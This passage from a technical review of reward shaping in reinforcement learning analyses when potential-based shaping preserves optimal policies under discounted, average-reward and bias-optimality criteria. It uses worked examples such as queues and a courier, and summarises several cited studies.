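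The reasoning reward meets a weaker condition, which is enough for most purposes. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) proves that training on intermediate rewards is safe for the final outcome exactly when, at every point in a run, each action that is best under those rewards is also best for the outcome. If several actions are equally good for the outcome, the intermediate rewards don't have to favor all of them. Under the reasoning reward, any right answer scores higher than any wrong one, so the condition holds if the model is free to choose any answer.

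A real model may have to trade accuracy against quality. Suppose one style of reasoning is right 95% of the time but has a quality rating of 0.2 out of 1, and another is right 90% of the time with a rating of 0.9. Their average scores are 0.80 and 0.88, so training favours the less accurate style. In the experiments, however, the extra reward raised average accuracy for all three models tested, by up to 3.9 percentage points over training on correctness alone.

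Wu and colleagues also cite potential-based shaping as a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which actions are best for the outcome. Their general definition allows a discount on intermediate rewards but not on the outcome. This difference matters when the agent can decide when to stop. Suppose an agent could answer now with a 70% chance of being right, or make five more tool calls and raise the chance to 85%. With a discount of 0.95 per step, waiting is worth 0.66, less than the 0.70 for answering now, so the agent answers too soon. Shaping with the same discount would preserve this mistake, so the discounts in both the return and the shaping term have to be 1.

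### Credit for individual steps

A designer can make shaping influence a method like GRPO by giving each token or action its own credit based on the change in potential. The algorithm then no longer sums the shaping rewards, so the telescoping argument guarantees very little.

Policy-gradient methods make a token more or less likely according to its credit. If the credit includes all shaping rewards from that token to the end of the answer, then with β = γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, these rewards add up to −Φ(s), where s is the text before the token. This sum is the same for every choice of token, so on average it favours none of them. If the credit includes only the immediate change, Φ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the text including the token, the shaping term depends on which token is chosen. Any later fall in potential then lowers the credit of later tokens, not that of the token that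 led to it.

For example, suppose one opening sentence raises the potential from 0 to 5 but leads to a wrong answer, worth 0. Another leaves the potential at 0 and leads to a right answer, worth 1. Over the whole answer, the first opening's gain of 5 is later lost, so the total rewards are 0 and 1. If each opening receives credit only for the immediate change in potential plus the final reward, the credits are 5 and 1, and training favours the opening that leads to the wrong answer.

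Immediate credit amounts to applying a return discount of 0 to the shaping rewards, much like GAE with λ = 0. It therefore depends just as heavily on an accurate potential.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested credit of this kind on mathematics problems. The researchers cut each solution into six segments and estimated the chance of success at each cut by having the model finish the solution several times. Each segment's credit was the undiscounted change in that chance. In one study, they normalised these credits within each solution and added them to the usual GRPO credit. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of ordinary GRPO when the added credits had a weight of 1 or less, but ended 12.4 points lower with a weight of 5.

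With properly summed shaping, multiplying the potential by 5 would not change the best policy. Here the larger weight cut accuracy from 25% to 12%, even though the potential was a good estimate and the direction of the added update stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy. Singh and colleagues think the model may have over-optimised the added reward.

The estimates also required generating many extra tokens. In a separate comparison with four continuations per cut, GRPO with the added reward scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. When both methods had the same token budget, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for GRPO with the added reward, and finished 14.3 points ahead.

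Zheng and colleagues had more success with PGPO, which also uses immediate changes in potential. At the end of a run, they replace the next state's potential with the actual final reward, so a successful last action gets credit.

In one example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, and is standing in front of the closed cabinet. In one failed attempt it opened the cabinet next, and in two others it went to different countertops. Credit based on each attempt's outcome was −0.46 for all three actions. The potential added 0.80 for opening the cabinet and subtracted about 0.6 for going to either countertop, because other attempts had gone better from the open cabinet. On household tasks of the kinds seen in training, the success rate was 89.7% with outcome-based credit alone and 80.3% with potential-based credit alone. It was 93.0% when they combined the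 two and gave the potential more weight on harder tasks.

When the discount for PGPO's potentials was lowered from 1 to 0.95, the value used for returns, success fell slightly, from 93.0% to 92.1% on familiar kinds of tasks and from 88.7% to 87.1% on unfamiliar ones. The discount is unlikely to be the cause, because PGPO's normalisation cancels it almost exactly. Chance variation between training runs is a more likely explanation.

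## Average reward: when shaping preserves the gain

An agent that maximises average reward has no return discount for the shaping term to match, so the safe form of shaping is undiscounted: F(s, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s). If the potential Φ is bounded, this term leaves the gain of every policy unchanged.

The proof takes two lines. Over T steps the shaping rewards add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which can't exceed the span of the potential in size. The gain divides the total reward by T, so shaping changes the average over T steps by at most

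(span of Φ)/T,

and this shrinks to zero as T grows. The division removes both end terms, the starting potential as well as the final one.

On the courier's near trip the undiscounted shaping rewards are 1 and −1, and on the far trip they are 1, 1, 1 and −3. They sum to zero over each round trip, so the gains stay at 1 and 1.25. Partway through a trip, shaping can shift the running average slightly, but the potential has a span of 3, so after 300 steps the error is at most 3/300 = 0.01.

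Shaping leaves every policy's gain unchanged, so it also preserves the ranking of policies and the differences between their gains. The argument also holds for policies that are stochastic or change over time.

It also covers potentials that change during training, provided the shaping term uses the same version when the agent enters a state and when it leaves one step later. The sum then telescopes to Φ_T(s_T) − Φ_0(s_0), where the subscript on Φ marks the version in use at that step. A single bound must hold for all versions, a condition Bahrpeyma also gives for the discounted theorem in endless tasks.

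### Potentials without a bound

Suppose the states are the integers on an endless line, the task gives no reward, and Φ(n) = n. An agent that always steps right earns 1 in shaping reward at every step, so shaping raises its gain from 0 to 1. An agent that stays where it is still has a gain of 0. Shaping therefore makes stepping right better than staying put, although the two are equally good in the original task. Stepping right would still have the higher gain if the task gave a reward of 0.5 per step for staying put.

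In general, shaping adds the limit of E[Φ(s_T)]/T to the gain. This limit is zero if the potential is bounded, or if its expected size grows more slowly than T. If the agent on the line steps left or right at random, its expected distance from the start grows like the square root of T, so the potential |n| leaves its gain unchanged. The expected square of the distance is exactly T, so the potential n² raises the gain by 1.

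In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) deliberately used an unbounded potential. In their main example, a server must choose which of two queues to serve. Jobs keep arriving, and if the server picks an empty queue too often, the other grows without limit. The agent minimises a cost equal to the total length of the queues. Pavse and colleagues added ℓ(s') − ℓ(s) to this cost, where ℓ measures congestion, such as the sum of the squared queue lengths.

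The shaped average cost equals the original average cost plus the limit of E[ℓ(s_T)]/T as T grows. Since ℓ is never negative, shaping can raise a policy's average cost but never lower it. If every optimal policy keeps the expected value of ℓ bounded, the shaped and original tasks have the same optimal policies. In terms of reward, the potential is −ℓ, which can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. The potential on the endless line does rise without limit, so it can reward an agent for moving along the line forever.

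In their experiments, agents trained with an average-reward version of PPO started from random behaviour and were never reset. On a two-queue task, about 40% of the unshaped agent's actions served an empty queue. The agent shaped using squared queue lengths as ℓ soon stopped doing this, and after 100,000 steps it had at most 20 jobs waiting in total with probability 0.95.

Pavse and colleagues then compared the methods on six queueing tasks, with 20 trials each. These agents also received compressed queue lengths as input, so the network didn't have to extrapolate to huge numbers. Ordinary PPO was unstable on all six tasks. On four of them, the new method beat or nearly matched MaxWeight, a strong scheduling rule that uses partial knowledge of the system's dynamics. Every method failed under one very heavy load. Compressing the inputs without shaping did not stabilise the agent, and shaping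 without compression did much worse than the two together.

The guarantee does not apply to one variant. When ℓ was the total queue length, the task cost overwhelmed the shaping on the noisiest queues, so Pavse and colleagues replaced the cost c with −1/(c + 1). The new cost ranks individual states in the same order, but it can rank averages differently. A queue that always has length 4 is shorter on average than one that alternates between 0 and 10, which averages 5. But the new cost averages −0.2 for the steady queue and about −0.55 for the alternating one, so an agent minimizing it would choose the queue that is longer on average.

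### The effect of a discounted shaping term

If β is below 1, the shaping term splits into a harmless part and a leftover reward:

βΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] − (1 − β)Φ(s').

With a bounded potential, the bracket adds nothing to the gain. The leftover reward arrives at every step, so its average does not fade. Write Φ̄^π(s) for the long-run average potential of policy π from state s, which exists for any fixed policy in a finite MDP. Then

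ρ'^π(s) = ρ^π(s) − (1 − β)Φ̄^π(s).

Suppose an agent can settle in a loop with a gain of 1 and a potential of 0, or in a loop with a gain of 0.9 and a potential of −20. The potential might be minus the distance to a charging station, which is 20 steps from the worse loop. Shaping with β = 0.99 leaves the better loop's gain at 1 but raises the worse loop's gain to 0.9 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.1. The agent then settles in the worse loop, far from the station the potential was meant to lead it towards. Any potential below −10 in that loop would have the same effect.

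The average potentials of two policies differ by at most the span of Φ, so the agent loses at most (1 − β) × (span of Φ) in gain. In the example, this bound is 0.2 and the loss is 0.1. Adding a constant to the potential changes every policy's gain by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A discounted shaping term preserves this ranking for every task reward only if, from each starting state, all policies have the same long-run average potential.

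The error can occur even with a good potential. Suppose a designer trains a discounted agent, uses its optimal value function V* as the potential for an average-reward agent, and keeps the old discount β in the shaping term. As before, the expected shaped reward is zero for the actions best under β and negative for all others. A policy optimal under β therefore has a shaped gain of zero, the highest possible, and the new agent learns to behave as the old one did.

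For the courier at β = 0.8, V* has a long-run average of 5 on the near trip and 6.33 on the far trip. The shaped gains are 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0 and 1.25 − 0.2 × 6.33 = −0.016, so the agent takes the near trip even though the far one earns 25% more per step. If the discount is removed from the shaping term, the same potential leaves the gains at 1 and 1.25.

### Code written for discounted agents

Researchers often build average-reward algorithms by adapting discounted ones, as *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) does for SAC. If a designer switches to the average-reward version and the shaping code is part of the environment, the new learner has no discount, but the shaping term still multiplies Φ(s') by 0.99. If the shaping function instead reads its discount from the learner's settings, the value may be missing and the function may use a default. The program will not report an error in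 either case, even though the designer has followed the usual advice to use γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The training log can reveal the mistake if the program records the shaping reward separately. Without a discount, the average shaping reward can be no larger in magnitude than the potential's span divided by the number of steps, so it must shrink towards zero. With the mistake, it would stay at 0.2 per step in the worse loop above, and the agent's estimate of its gain would settle at 1.1 while the task reward averaged 0.9. A quicker test is to check the shaping reward for standing still, which should be exactly zero in every state.

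Code written for tasks that end can cause a different error. In many endless tasks the agent jumps back to a starting state after reaching a goal, and this jump is an ordinary transition. If the program skips its shaping reward, the potentials no longer cancel around the cycle. Suppose two goals are each five steps from the start, counting the jump, and give rewards of 5 and 3. The start and the better goal have potential 0, and the worse goal has potential 10. Without shaping, the gains are 1 and 0.6. With shaping on every transition except the jump, the agent receives a net shaping reward of 10 on each visit to the worse goal, which raises that goal's gain to (3 + 10)/5 = 2.6.

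### How much shaping can ease learning

In *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, Dai and Walter (2019) used the same telescoping sum to prove that undiscounted shaping leaves every policy's gain unchanged. They then asked how much shaping could help an agent learn, as measured by regret, the reward an agent misses over T steps compared with earning the best possible gain throughout.

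Their analysis centres on UCRL2, an algorithm that considers all the MDPs consistent with its data so far and acts as if the most favourable one were true. It loses reward when it overrates a state. Earlier bounds on its regret depended on the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. The diameter ignores rewards, so these bounds would be the same for a task that gives the maximum reward in every state and a task with the same transitions that gives reward in only one state, which the agent has to find.

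Dai and Walter replaced it with the maximum expected hitting cost. To compute it:

1. Choose a starting state and a destination.
2. For a given policy, count each step's shortfall, the highest possible reward minus the reward received, and add up the shortfalls until the agent first reaches the destination.
3. Take the expected total and find the policy that makes it smallest.
4. Repeat for every pair of states and keep the largest result.

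The cost limits how much two states can differ in value, because an agent in the worse state can always travel to the better one and lose no more than the shortfalls on the way. The cost is at most the diameter times the highest possible reward. Dai and Walter's regret bound for UCRL2 grows in proportion to the cost once it is above 1. The corresponding bound on the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows with the square of the cost, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the cost cuts that bound to about a quarter.

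#### The two-state example

In Dai and Walter's example, the highest reward is 1. Every action gives a reward of 0.89 in state 1 and 0.90 in state 2. In each state the agent can stay or try to move. Each attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.05, so moving takes 20 steps on average. The agent should move to state 2 and stay there, but it can't tell this from the immediate rewards because both actions in a state give the same reward.

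The expected hitting cost is 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 from state 1 to state 2 and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 from state 2 to state 1, so the maximum expected hitting cost is 2.2, compared with a diameter of 20. Dai and Walter gave state 1 a potential of 0 and state 2 a potential of 0.1. With this shaping, trying to move has an expected reward of 0.895 in either state, which is more than the reward for staying in state 1 and less than the reward for staying in state 2. Both hitting costs become 2.1.

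That is a reduction of less than 5%. The reduction is larger when the costs in the two directions are more unequal. If the reward in state 2 were almost the maximum, the cost of the return trip would be close to zero, and equalizing the two costs would nearly halve the larger one.

Shaping can at most halve the maximum one-way cost. It lowers the cost of going from s to s' by Φ(s') − Φ(s) and raises the cost of the return by the same amount, so the round-trip total stays the same. For the pair with the maximum one-way cost, this total is at least that maximum, so after shaping one of the two directions must still cost at least half the original maximum. Shaping also can't more than double the maximum, because removing the shaping, which is the same as adding the opposite potential, would then reduce the maximum by more than half.

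The theorem requires a finite maximum cost and a best gain below the highest possible reward. The shaped rewards must also stay within the original range, because the proof requires nonnegative shortfalls. Dai and Walter note that a designer who doesn't know the task's rewards can't be sure this last condition holds. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates the result with the same example.

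#### What the factor of two limits

A small change to the example shows that shaping can help an agent without lowering this cost. The change gives state 2 a potential of 0.2 and uses the expected shaping reward for each action, so that no reward exceeds 1. The right action then has a reward of 0.90 in both states, and the wrong one 0.89, so an agent that maximizes only the next reward will act optimally. Yet the cost from state 1 to state 2 is now 2.0 and the cost of returning is 2.2, so the maximum is the same as before shaping.

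The improvement appears in the span of the optimal bias, which measures how much better one starting state is than another under optimal play. In the original task the span is 0.2, because an agent that starts in state 1 earns 0.01 less per step for about 20 steps. The new potential reduces it to zero. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) notes that this span appears in many regret bounds for average-reward learning, and in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) it helps determine how much data an agent needs. Dai and Walter pointed out that algorithms at the time had to know a bound on the span in advance to benefit from it. The algorithm in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) instead estimates differences in bias from its data.

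Dai and Walter also said that their limit mainly concerns algorithms like UCRL2. They suggested that shaping might matter more for ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent usually takes the action it thinks best and occasionally a random one. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this. In tasks that end, its measure of how efficiently such an agent explores depends on the rewards only through the returns of policies, which shaping doesn't change if the potential is zero at the start and end. But this kind of theory leaves out the agent's initial value estimates, and by Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping has the same effect as changing those estimates.

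### Potentials that depend on the action

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, developed a training method for average reward in which the potential can depend on the action as well as the state. A designer can then mark a move as good or bad directly. Their shaping reward is

F(s, a, s') = Φ(s', a*) − Φ(s, a),

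where a* is the best action in s' for the original task.

This sum telescopes only if the agent takes the best action at every step. Otherwise, the agent receives Φ(s, a*) on reaching state s and loses Φ(s, a) when it takes action a. The shaping therefore adds the long-run average of Φ(s, a*) − Φ(s, a) to a policy's gain. If the potential correctly assigns low values to bad actions, this difference is positive for every bad action, and the shaped rewards favour the wrong behaviour.

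For example, take a task with one state where action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0.5, and let the potentials be 1 for a and −1 for b. The shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0 for a and 1 − (−1) = 2 for b, so the shaped rewards are 1 and 2.5. An ordinary average-reward agent trained on them would choose b.

Jiang and colleagues avoid this by having the agent learn Q̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a) instead of the best policy for the shaped task. Here Q* measures an action's value relative to the best gain. They proved that Q̂ solves a modified Bellman equation, which links the value of each action to the values of the actions that can follow it. The designer recovers the optimal policy by choosing the action with the highest Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a). In the one-state task, Q* is 0 for a and −0.5 for b, so Q̂ is −1 for a and 0.5 for b. Choosing by Q̂ alone would give b, but adding the potential restores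 the values 0 and −0.5, which favor a. If the potential depended only on the state, adding it would change the values of all actions in that state equally, and Q̂ alone would be enough.

The agent doesn't know a* during training, so it uses the action with the highest current Q̂ + Φ. Substituting this into the learning rule shows why the method tolerates bad advice. The shaped update to Q̂ is

r + Φ(s', a*) − Φ(s, a) + Q̂(s', a*) − ρ − Q̂(s, a),

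where ρ is the agent's estimate of the gain. Writing W for Q̂ + Φ turns this into r + W(s', a*) − ρ − W(s, a), the update of an unshaped agent with values W. When the agent stores its values in a table, the method is therefore the same as ordinary learning with initial values raised by Φ(s, a), and experience gradually overwrites bad initial values. With a neural network the two are no longer identical, because the fixed Φ is added to whatever the network outputs.

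Jiang and colleagues' equation determines Q̂ only up to a constant, although they call Q̂ its unique solution. Adding the same constant to every value raises both sides of the equation equally. The same is true of average-reward Bellman equations in general, as *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) notes. The slip has no practical effect, since adding a constant to every action's value doesn't change which action has the highest value.

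#### Writing the potential as a rule

The designer states advice as a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "always keep the human visible". An algorithm then finds every pair of state and action from which the agent can guarantee that it will keep following the rule. These pairs get a high potential and all others get a lower one, for example minus the distance to the nearest good state. The algorithm requires the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities.

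Jiang and colleagues compared this method with unshaped learning and with shielding, which blocks any action that would break the rule. The unshaped agents learned with differential Q-learning, an average-reward method that has a proof of convergence, unlike the older R-learning.

In the sweeping task, a robot that could move up to three cells per step cleaned a small building where dirt kept appearing. In the cart-pole task, a cart had to balance a pole while staying within 2.4 units of the centre. Jiang and colleagues removed the usual resets, so a cart that strayed too far had to return without one. In the grid task, an agent on a 6-by-6 grid earned 100 for reaching a goal and then jumped to a random cell. The sweeping and grid results are averages over 100 runs.

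| Task | Advice | Flaw in the advice | Shielding | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | Stay in the kitchen | None | Good from the start | Soon caught up |
| Sweeping | Stay in the kitchen | Dirt in the corridor too | Missed the corridor | Learned to sweep both |
| Sweeping | Keep the human visible | None | Best | Fell short of the optimum |
| Sweeping | Keep the human visible, stay in the corridor | The two can conflict | Missed dirt in the corridor | Best |
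| Cart-pole | Stay within 2.4 units | None | Far better than unshaped | Far better than unshaped |
| Cart-pole | Stay within 2 units | Range too narrow | Worse than shaping | Best |
| Grid | Move only down or right | None | Best | Better than unshaped |
| Grid | Move only down or right | A wall in the way | Stayed below the maximum | Better than unshaped |

Shielding did at least as well as shaping when the advice was right, but worse when it was wrong. In the third row, the shaped agent kept choosing some actions at random throughout training, and losing sight of the human hurt its performance because dirt appeared only where the human had been. In the fourth row, the shield could enforce only the rule about the human, because no action satisfied both rules once the human left the corridor. The shaped agent could use both pieces of advice because the designer added the two potentials together.

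On the grid, the potential built from the rule did about as well as the distance-based potential of Ng and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues report that their results are not sensitive to the exact values of the potential, but when they multiplied the penalty for leaving the range by 1, 10 and 100 on cart-pole, 100 helped most. This is consistent with the equivalence between shaping and setting initial values, because the scale of the initial values can affect how fast an agent learns.

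### Priority and recent work

Jiang and colleagues describe their method as, to the best of their knowledge, the first reward-shaping framework for average-reward learning. But Dai and Walter proved in 2019 that shaping with a state-based potential preserves every policy's gain, and Jiang and colleagues do not cite them. The claim to be first is fair for the training method, the action-dependent potentials and the experiments. Dai and Walter tested no learning agent and used shaping mainly to compare equivalent reward functions.

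The later paper's background section defines shaping as γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with γ strictly between 0 and 1, but the shaping term in its theorem has no discount. A programmer who copies the definition instead of the theorem will make the mistake described above and shift the gains.

Research on shaping still rarely covers average reward. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review assumes a discount below 1, and its discussion of less standard settings covers tasks that end, partial observability and multiple agents, but not average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, like the work of Jiang and colleagues, uses formal rules with average reward. But its rules define the task itself, so an agent that breaks them has failed, whereas the cleaning robot was free to lose sight of the human whenever that led to more cleaning.

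## Why shaping can change which policy is bias-optimal

Several policies can share the highest gain, because a finite amount of extra reward doesn't change the gain. Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, illustrate this with two states. In the first, the agent chooses between a reward of 100 and a reward of 1. Either choice takes it to the second state, where it earns 1 per step forever. Both policies have a gain of 1, even though taking the 100 is clearly better. Bias breaks the tie by summing the differences between a policy's rewards and its gain, which gives 99 for the policy that takes the 100 and 0 for the other.

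Undiscounted shaping with a bounded potential does not change any policy's gain, so the same policies remain tied for the highest gain, but it can change which of them has the highest bias.

### The definition of bias

Let ρ be the gain of policy π from state s, and let

B_n = E[(r_0 − ρ) + (r_1 − ρ) + … + (r_{n−1} − ρ)]

be the expected amount by which the first n rewards exceed n times the gain. If B_n approaches a limit as n grows, that limit is the bias. When a policy repeats a fixed cycle, B_n may never settle. The courier's near trip gives rewards of 0 and 2 in turn with a gain of 1, so B_n alternates between −1 and 0. The standard definition, which Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, also use, therefore takes an average first:

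h^π(s) = lim (B_1 + B_2 + … + B_N)/N as N → ∞.

This limit exists for every fixed policy in a finite MDP, and it equals the ordinary limit of B_n whenever B_n converges. From the depot, the near trip has a bias of −0.5. Jiang and colleagues define their action values by the plain infinite sum, which does not converge for a cycle like this one.

The courier's far trip gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 5, so its gain is 1.25 and its bias is −1.875. Its bias is lower than the near trip's, even though it earns more in the long run. Bias is therefore useful only for comparing policies with the same gain. A policy is bias-optimal if it is gain-optimal and has the highest bias of all gain-optimal policies from every state. Some deterministic policy always meets this condition, a standard result restated in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025).

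Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of two loops that have the same gain but different biases. At a fork, an agent chooses which loop to repeat forever. Loop A gives 2 on the way out and 0 on the way back, while loop B gives 0 and then 2. Both have a gain of 1, but from the fork, loop A has a bias of 0.5 and loop B has a bias of −0.5. Loop A has given 2 more in total after an odd number of steps and the same amount after an even number, so on average it is ahead by 1.

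### How shaping shifts the bias

Over n steps, the shaping rewards Φ(s') − Φ(s) add up to Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). Since the gain stays the same, B_n changes by

E[Φ(s_n)] − Φ(s_0).

Averaging over n, as the definition requires, turns the first term into the long-run average potential Φ̄^π(s). The second term is just the potential of the starting state. So

h'^π(s) = h^π(s) − Φ(s) + Φ̄^π(s),

where h' is the bias with shaping. The starting potential is the same for every policy, but the long-run average potential depends on where the policy spends its time.

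The matrix formulas in Yu and Heidt's paper give the same result. Let P be the matrix of a policy's transition probabilities, P* the matrix of the long-run share of time it spends in each state, and I the identity matrix. The bias is Z(r − ρ), where the matrix Z satisfies Z(P − I) = P* − I. The expected shaping reward is (P − I)Φ, so shaping adds Z(P − I)Φ = (P* − I)Φ to the bias. This added term is the long-run average potential minus the potential of the starting state.

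We can check the formula on the courier's near trip. The potentials are 1 at the depot and 2 at the near shop, so the average potential is 1.5 and the formula gives a new bias of −0.5 − 1 + 1.5 = 0 at the depot. This is correct because the shaped rewards are 1 on the way out and 2 − 1 = 1 on the way back, both equal to the gain.

Unlike the gain, the bias is not divided by the number of steps, so it still depends on the final potential. An agent that settles in high-potential states collects shaping reward for getting there, and later shaping rewards never fully cancel it.

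In Schneckenreither's example, suppose the far end of loop B has a potential of K and the other states have 0. The average potential is 0 on loop A and K/2 on loop B, so the biases from the fork become 0.5 for loop A and −0.5 + K/2 for loop B. Loop B has the higher bias when K is above 2. At K = 2, the shaping moves loop B's reward of 2 from the second step to the first, so the two loops give identical rewards.

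### When the bias-optimal policy stays the same

If only one deterministic policy is gain-optimal, it is also bias-optimal, with or without shaping. For the courier, only the far trip has the highest gain, so no bounded potential can make another route bias-optimal.

Shaping preserves the bias order of policies tied for the highest gain when they all have the same long-run average potential from each starting state. This happens when they end up in the same routine and differ only in how they get there. In Lewis and Puterman's two-state example, the agent ends in the second state whichever reward it takes, so shaping shifts both biases equally. *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies* (Mahadevan, 1996) illustrates a weakness of the gain criterion with policies that all reach a goal where the agent then stays, but at different costs. If there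 is only one such goal, shaping also preserves their ranking by cost.

With several goals, the average potential depends on which goal the agent reaches. An undiscounted task that ends is a special case in which the goals are final states. If these states give no further reward, every policy has a gain of 0 and its bias is its expected total reward. When their potentials differ, as in the maze with two exits, shaping can change which policy is optimal. Setting the potential to zero in every final state prevents this because it gives all policies the same long-run average potential.

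When the average potentials differ, the winner may still survive. A bias-optimal policy π* remains ahead of a gain-optimal rival π from state s if

h^π*(s) − h^π(s) > Φ̄^π(s) − Φ̄^π*(s).

The right-hand side is at most the span of the potential. The same reasoning bounds the loss when shaping changes which policy is bias-optimal. If π' is bias-optimal with shaping, its true bias is below that of π* by at most Φ̄^π'(s) − Φ̄^π*(s), which is at most the span. The agent incurs this loss once, so it does not grow with running time.

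A designer who knows the transitions but not the task reward needs a stronger condition. If the task reward is zero, every policy has zero gain and zero bias, so all policies are bias-optimal. Shaping preserves this tie only if all policies have the same long-run average potential from each start state. That condition is also sufficient for any other task reward, because shaping then shifts every policy's bias equally. A discounted shaping term preserves the ranking of policies by gain under the same condition.

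### A queue with two equally good limits

Suppose each step at a service desk brings either an arrival or a service completion, with probability 1/2 each. A completion at an empty desk has no effect. The manager may turn an arriving customer away, and every customer admitted pays 6. Each customer present at the start of a step costs 1 for that step. There is room for at most two customers, so the manager can cap the number present at one or two.

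Suppose first that customers pay on entry. With a limit of one, a customer enters and pays half the time when the system is empty, so the expected reward in that state is 3. The expected reward is −1 when one customer is present. The system spends half its time in each state, so the gain is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With a limit of two, the expected rewards with zero, one and two customers are 3, 2 and −2. The system spends a third of its time in each state, so the gain is again (3 + 2 − 2)/3 = 1.

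Now suppose customers pay when their service is complete. The expected rewards become 0 and 2 under the smaller limit, and 0, 2 and 1 under the larger one. Both gains are still 1, but the order of the biases changes.

| Limit | Average number in system | Bias from empty, payment on entry | Bias from empty, payment on completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 14/3 ≈ 4.67 | −4/3 ≈ −1.33 |

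With payment on entry, the larger limit is ahead by 8/3. With payment on completion, the smaller limit is ahead by 1/3.

Moving the payment is an example of potential-based shaping. Let the potential be −6 times the number of customers in the system. Each admission lowers the potential by 6 and cancels the payment on entry, and each completion raises it by 6 and supplies the payment then. The holding costs don't change. Starting from an empty system, where the potential is 0, the bias formula gives

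2 − 6 × 0.5 = −1 and 14/3 − 6 × 1 = −4/3.

With the larger limit, the system contains half a customer more on average. Under payment on completion, customers in the system have not yet paid, so average outstanding payments are 3 higher with the larger limit. This is slightly more than the larger limit's lead of 8/3 under payment on entry.

The manager could also charge x on completion and the rest on entry. The larger limit's bias then exceeds the smaller's by 8/3 − x/2, so the smaller limit has the higher bias when x is above 16/3, or about 5.33.

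The same change can occur even if no payment is deferred. A designer who wants a learning agent to avoid congestion might use a potential of −6 per waiting customer, much as Pavse and colleagues shaped their queueing tasks with a measure of congestion. If customers pay on entry, the larger limit is bias-optimal in the original task, but this potential makes the smaller limit bias-optimal in the shaped task.

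### Why the Bellman equation does not reveal the change

When the best gain ρ is the same from every state, the average-reward Bellman equation is

ρ + h(s) = max_a E[r + h(s')],

where h(s) is a relative value, which measures how good a state is compared with others. A policy is greedy if it always chooses an action that attains the maximum. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) notes that greedy policies are gain-optimal but that gain-optimal policies need not be greedy. For example, taking the reward of 1 instead of 100 in Lewis and Puterman's example is gain-optimal but not greedy.

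If h solves this equation for the original task, then h − Φ solves it for the shaped task. To see this, substitute the shaped reward and the new relative values into the right-hand side:

E[r + Φ(s') − Φ(s) + h(s') − Φ(s')] = E[r + h(s')] − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the greedy actions are the same with and without shaping.

In the queue, both limits are greedy. The table sets the relative value of an empty system to 0 and gives the average relative value under each limit.

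| Customers in system | Relative value, payment on entry | Relative value, payment on completion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −10 | 2 |
| Average with limit 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Average with limit 2 | −14/3 | 4/3 |

When one customer is present and another arrives, the manager can turn the newcomer away, or admit them for a payment of 6 and move to a state that is worse by 6, so the two choices are equally good. If customers instead pay on completion, admission brings no immediate payment and leads to a state with the same relative value, so the choices tie again.

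Because of the tie, admitting a second customer once does not change the bias, but admitting one at every opportunity does. Schneckenreither describes the same effect at the fork. An agent that otherwise follows loop A can go around loop B once without lowering its bias of 0.5, but if it follows loop B forever, its bias falls to −0.5. The Bellman equation evaluates an action assuming a fixed continuation, so it does not capture the effect of making the same choice forever.

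Another condition is therefore needed to choose among the greedy policies. A greedy policy π satisfies ρ + h(s) = E[r + h(s')] in every state, so its expected reward exceeds the gain by h(s) − E[h(s')]. Adding up these differences gives

h^π(s) = h(s) − h̄^π(s),

where h̄^π(s) is the long-run average of h under the policy. Thus the greedy policy with the lowest average relative value has the highest bias. In the table, that is the larger limit with payment on entry and the smaller limit with payment on completion. The empty system has a relative value of 0, so the negatives of the four averages are exactly the biases calculated earlier.

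The best policy spends its time in states with low relative values. All greedy policies have the same long-run average reward, so one that moves to a worse state must have collected extra reward on the way. Under payment on entry, the policy with the larger limit takes another 6 as it moves to the worst state.

Yu and Heidt write the condition as a second Bellman equation, in which the reward is the negative of the optimal bias and only the greedy actions are available. Lewis and Puterman (2001), in *A probabilistic analysis of bias optimality in unichain Markov decision processes*, likewise reduce finding a bias-optimal policy to minimising average cost. They use this to explain why bias discounts future rewards even though its formula contains no discount. An older method, in *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem*, solves three ordinary decision problems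 in sequence.

In the queue, the relative values are unique up to a constant, so shaping changes them from h to h − Φ and changes the reward in this second problem from −h to −h + Φ. The potential does not change which actions are greedy, but it acts as an ordinary reward when the agent chooses among them.

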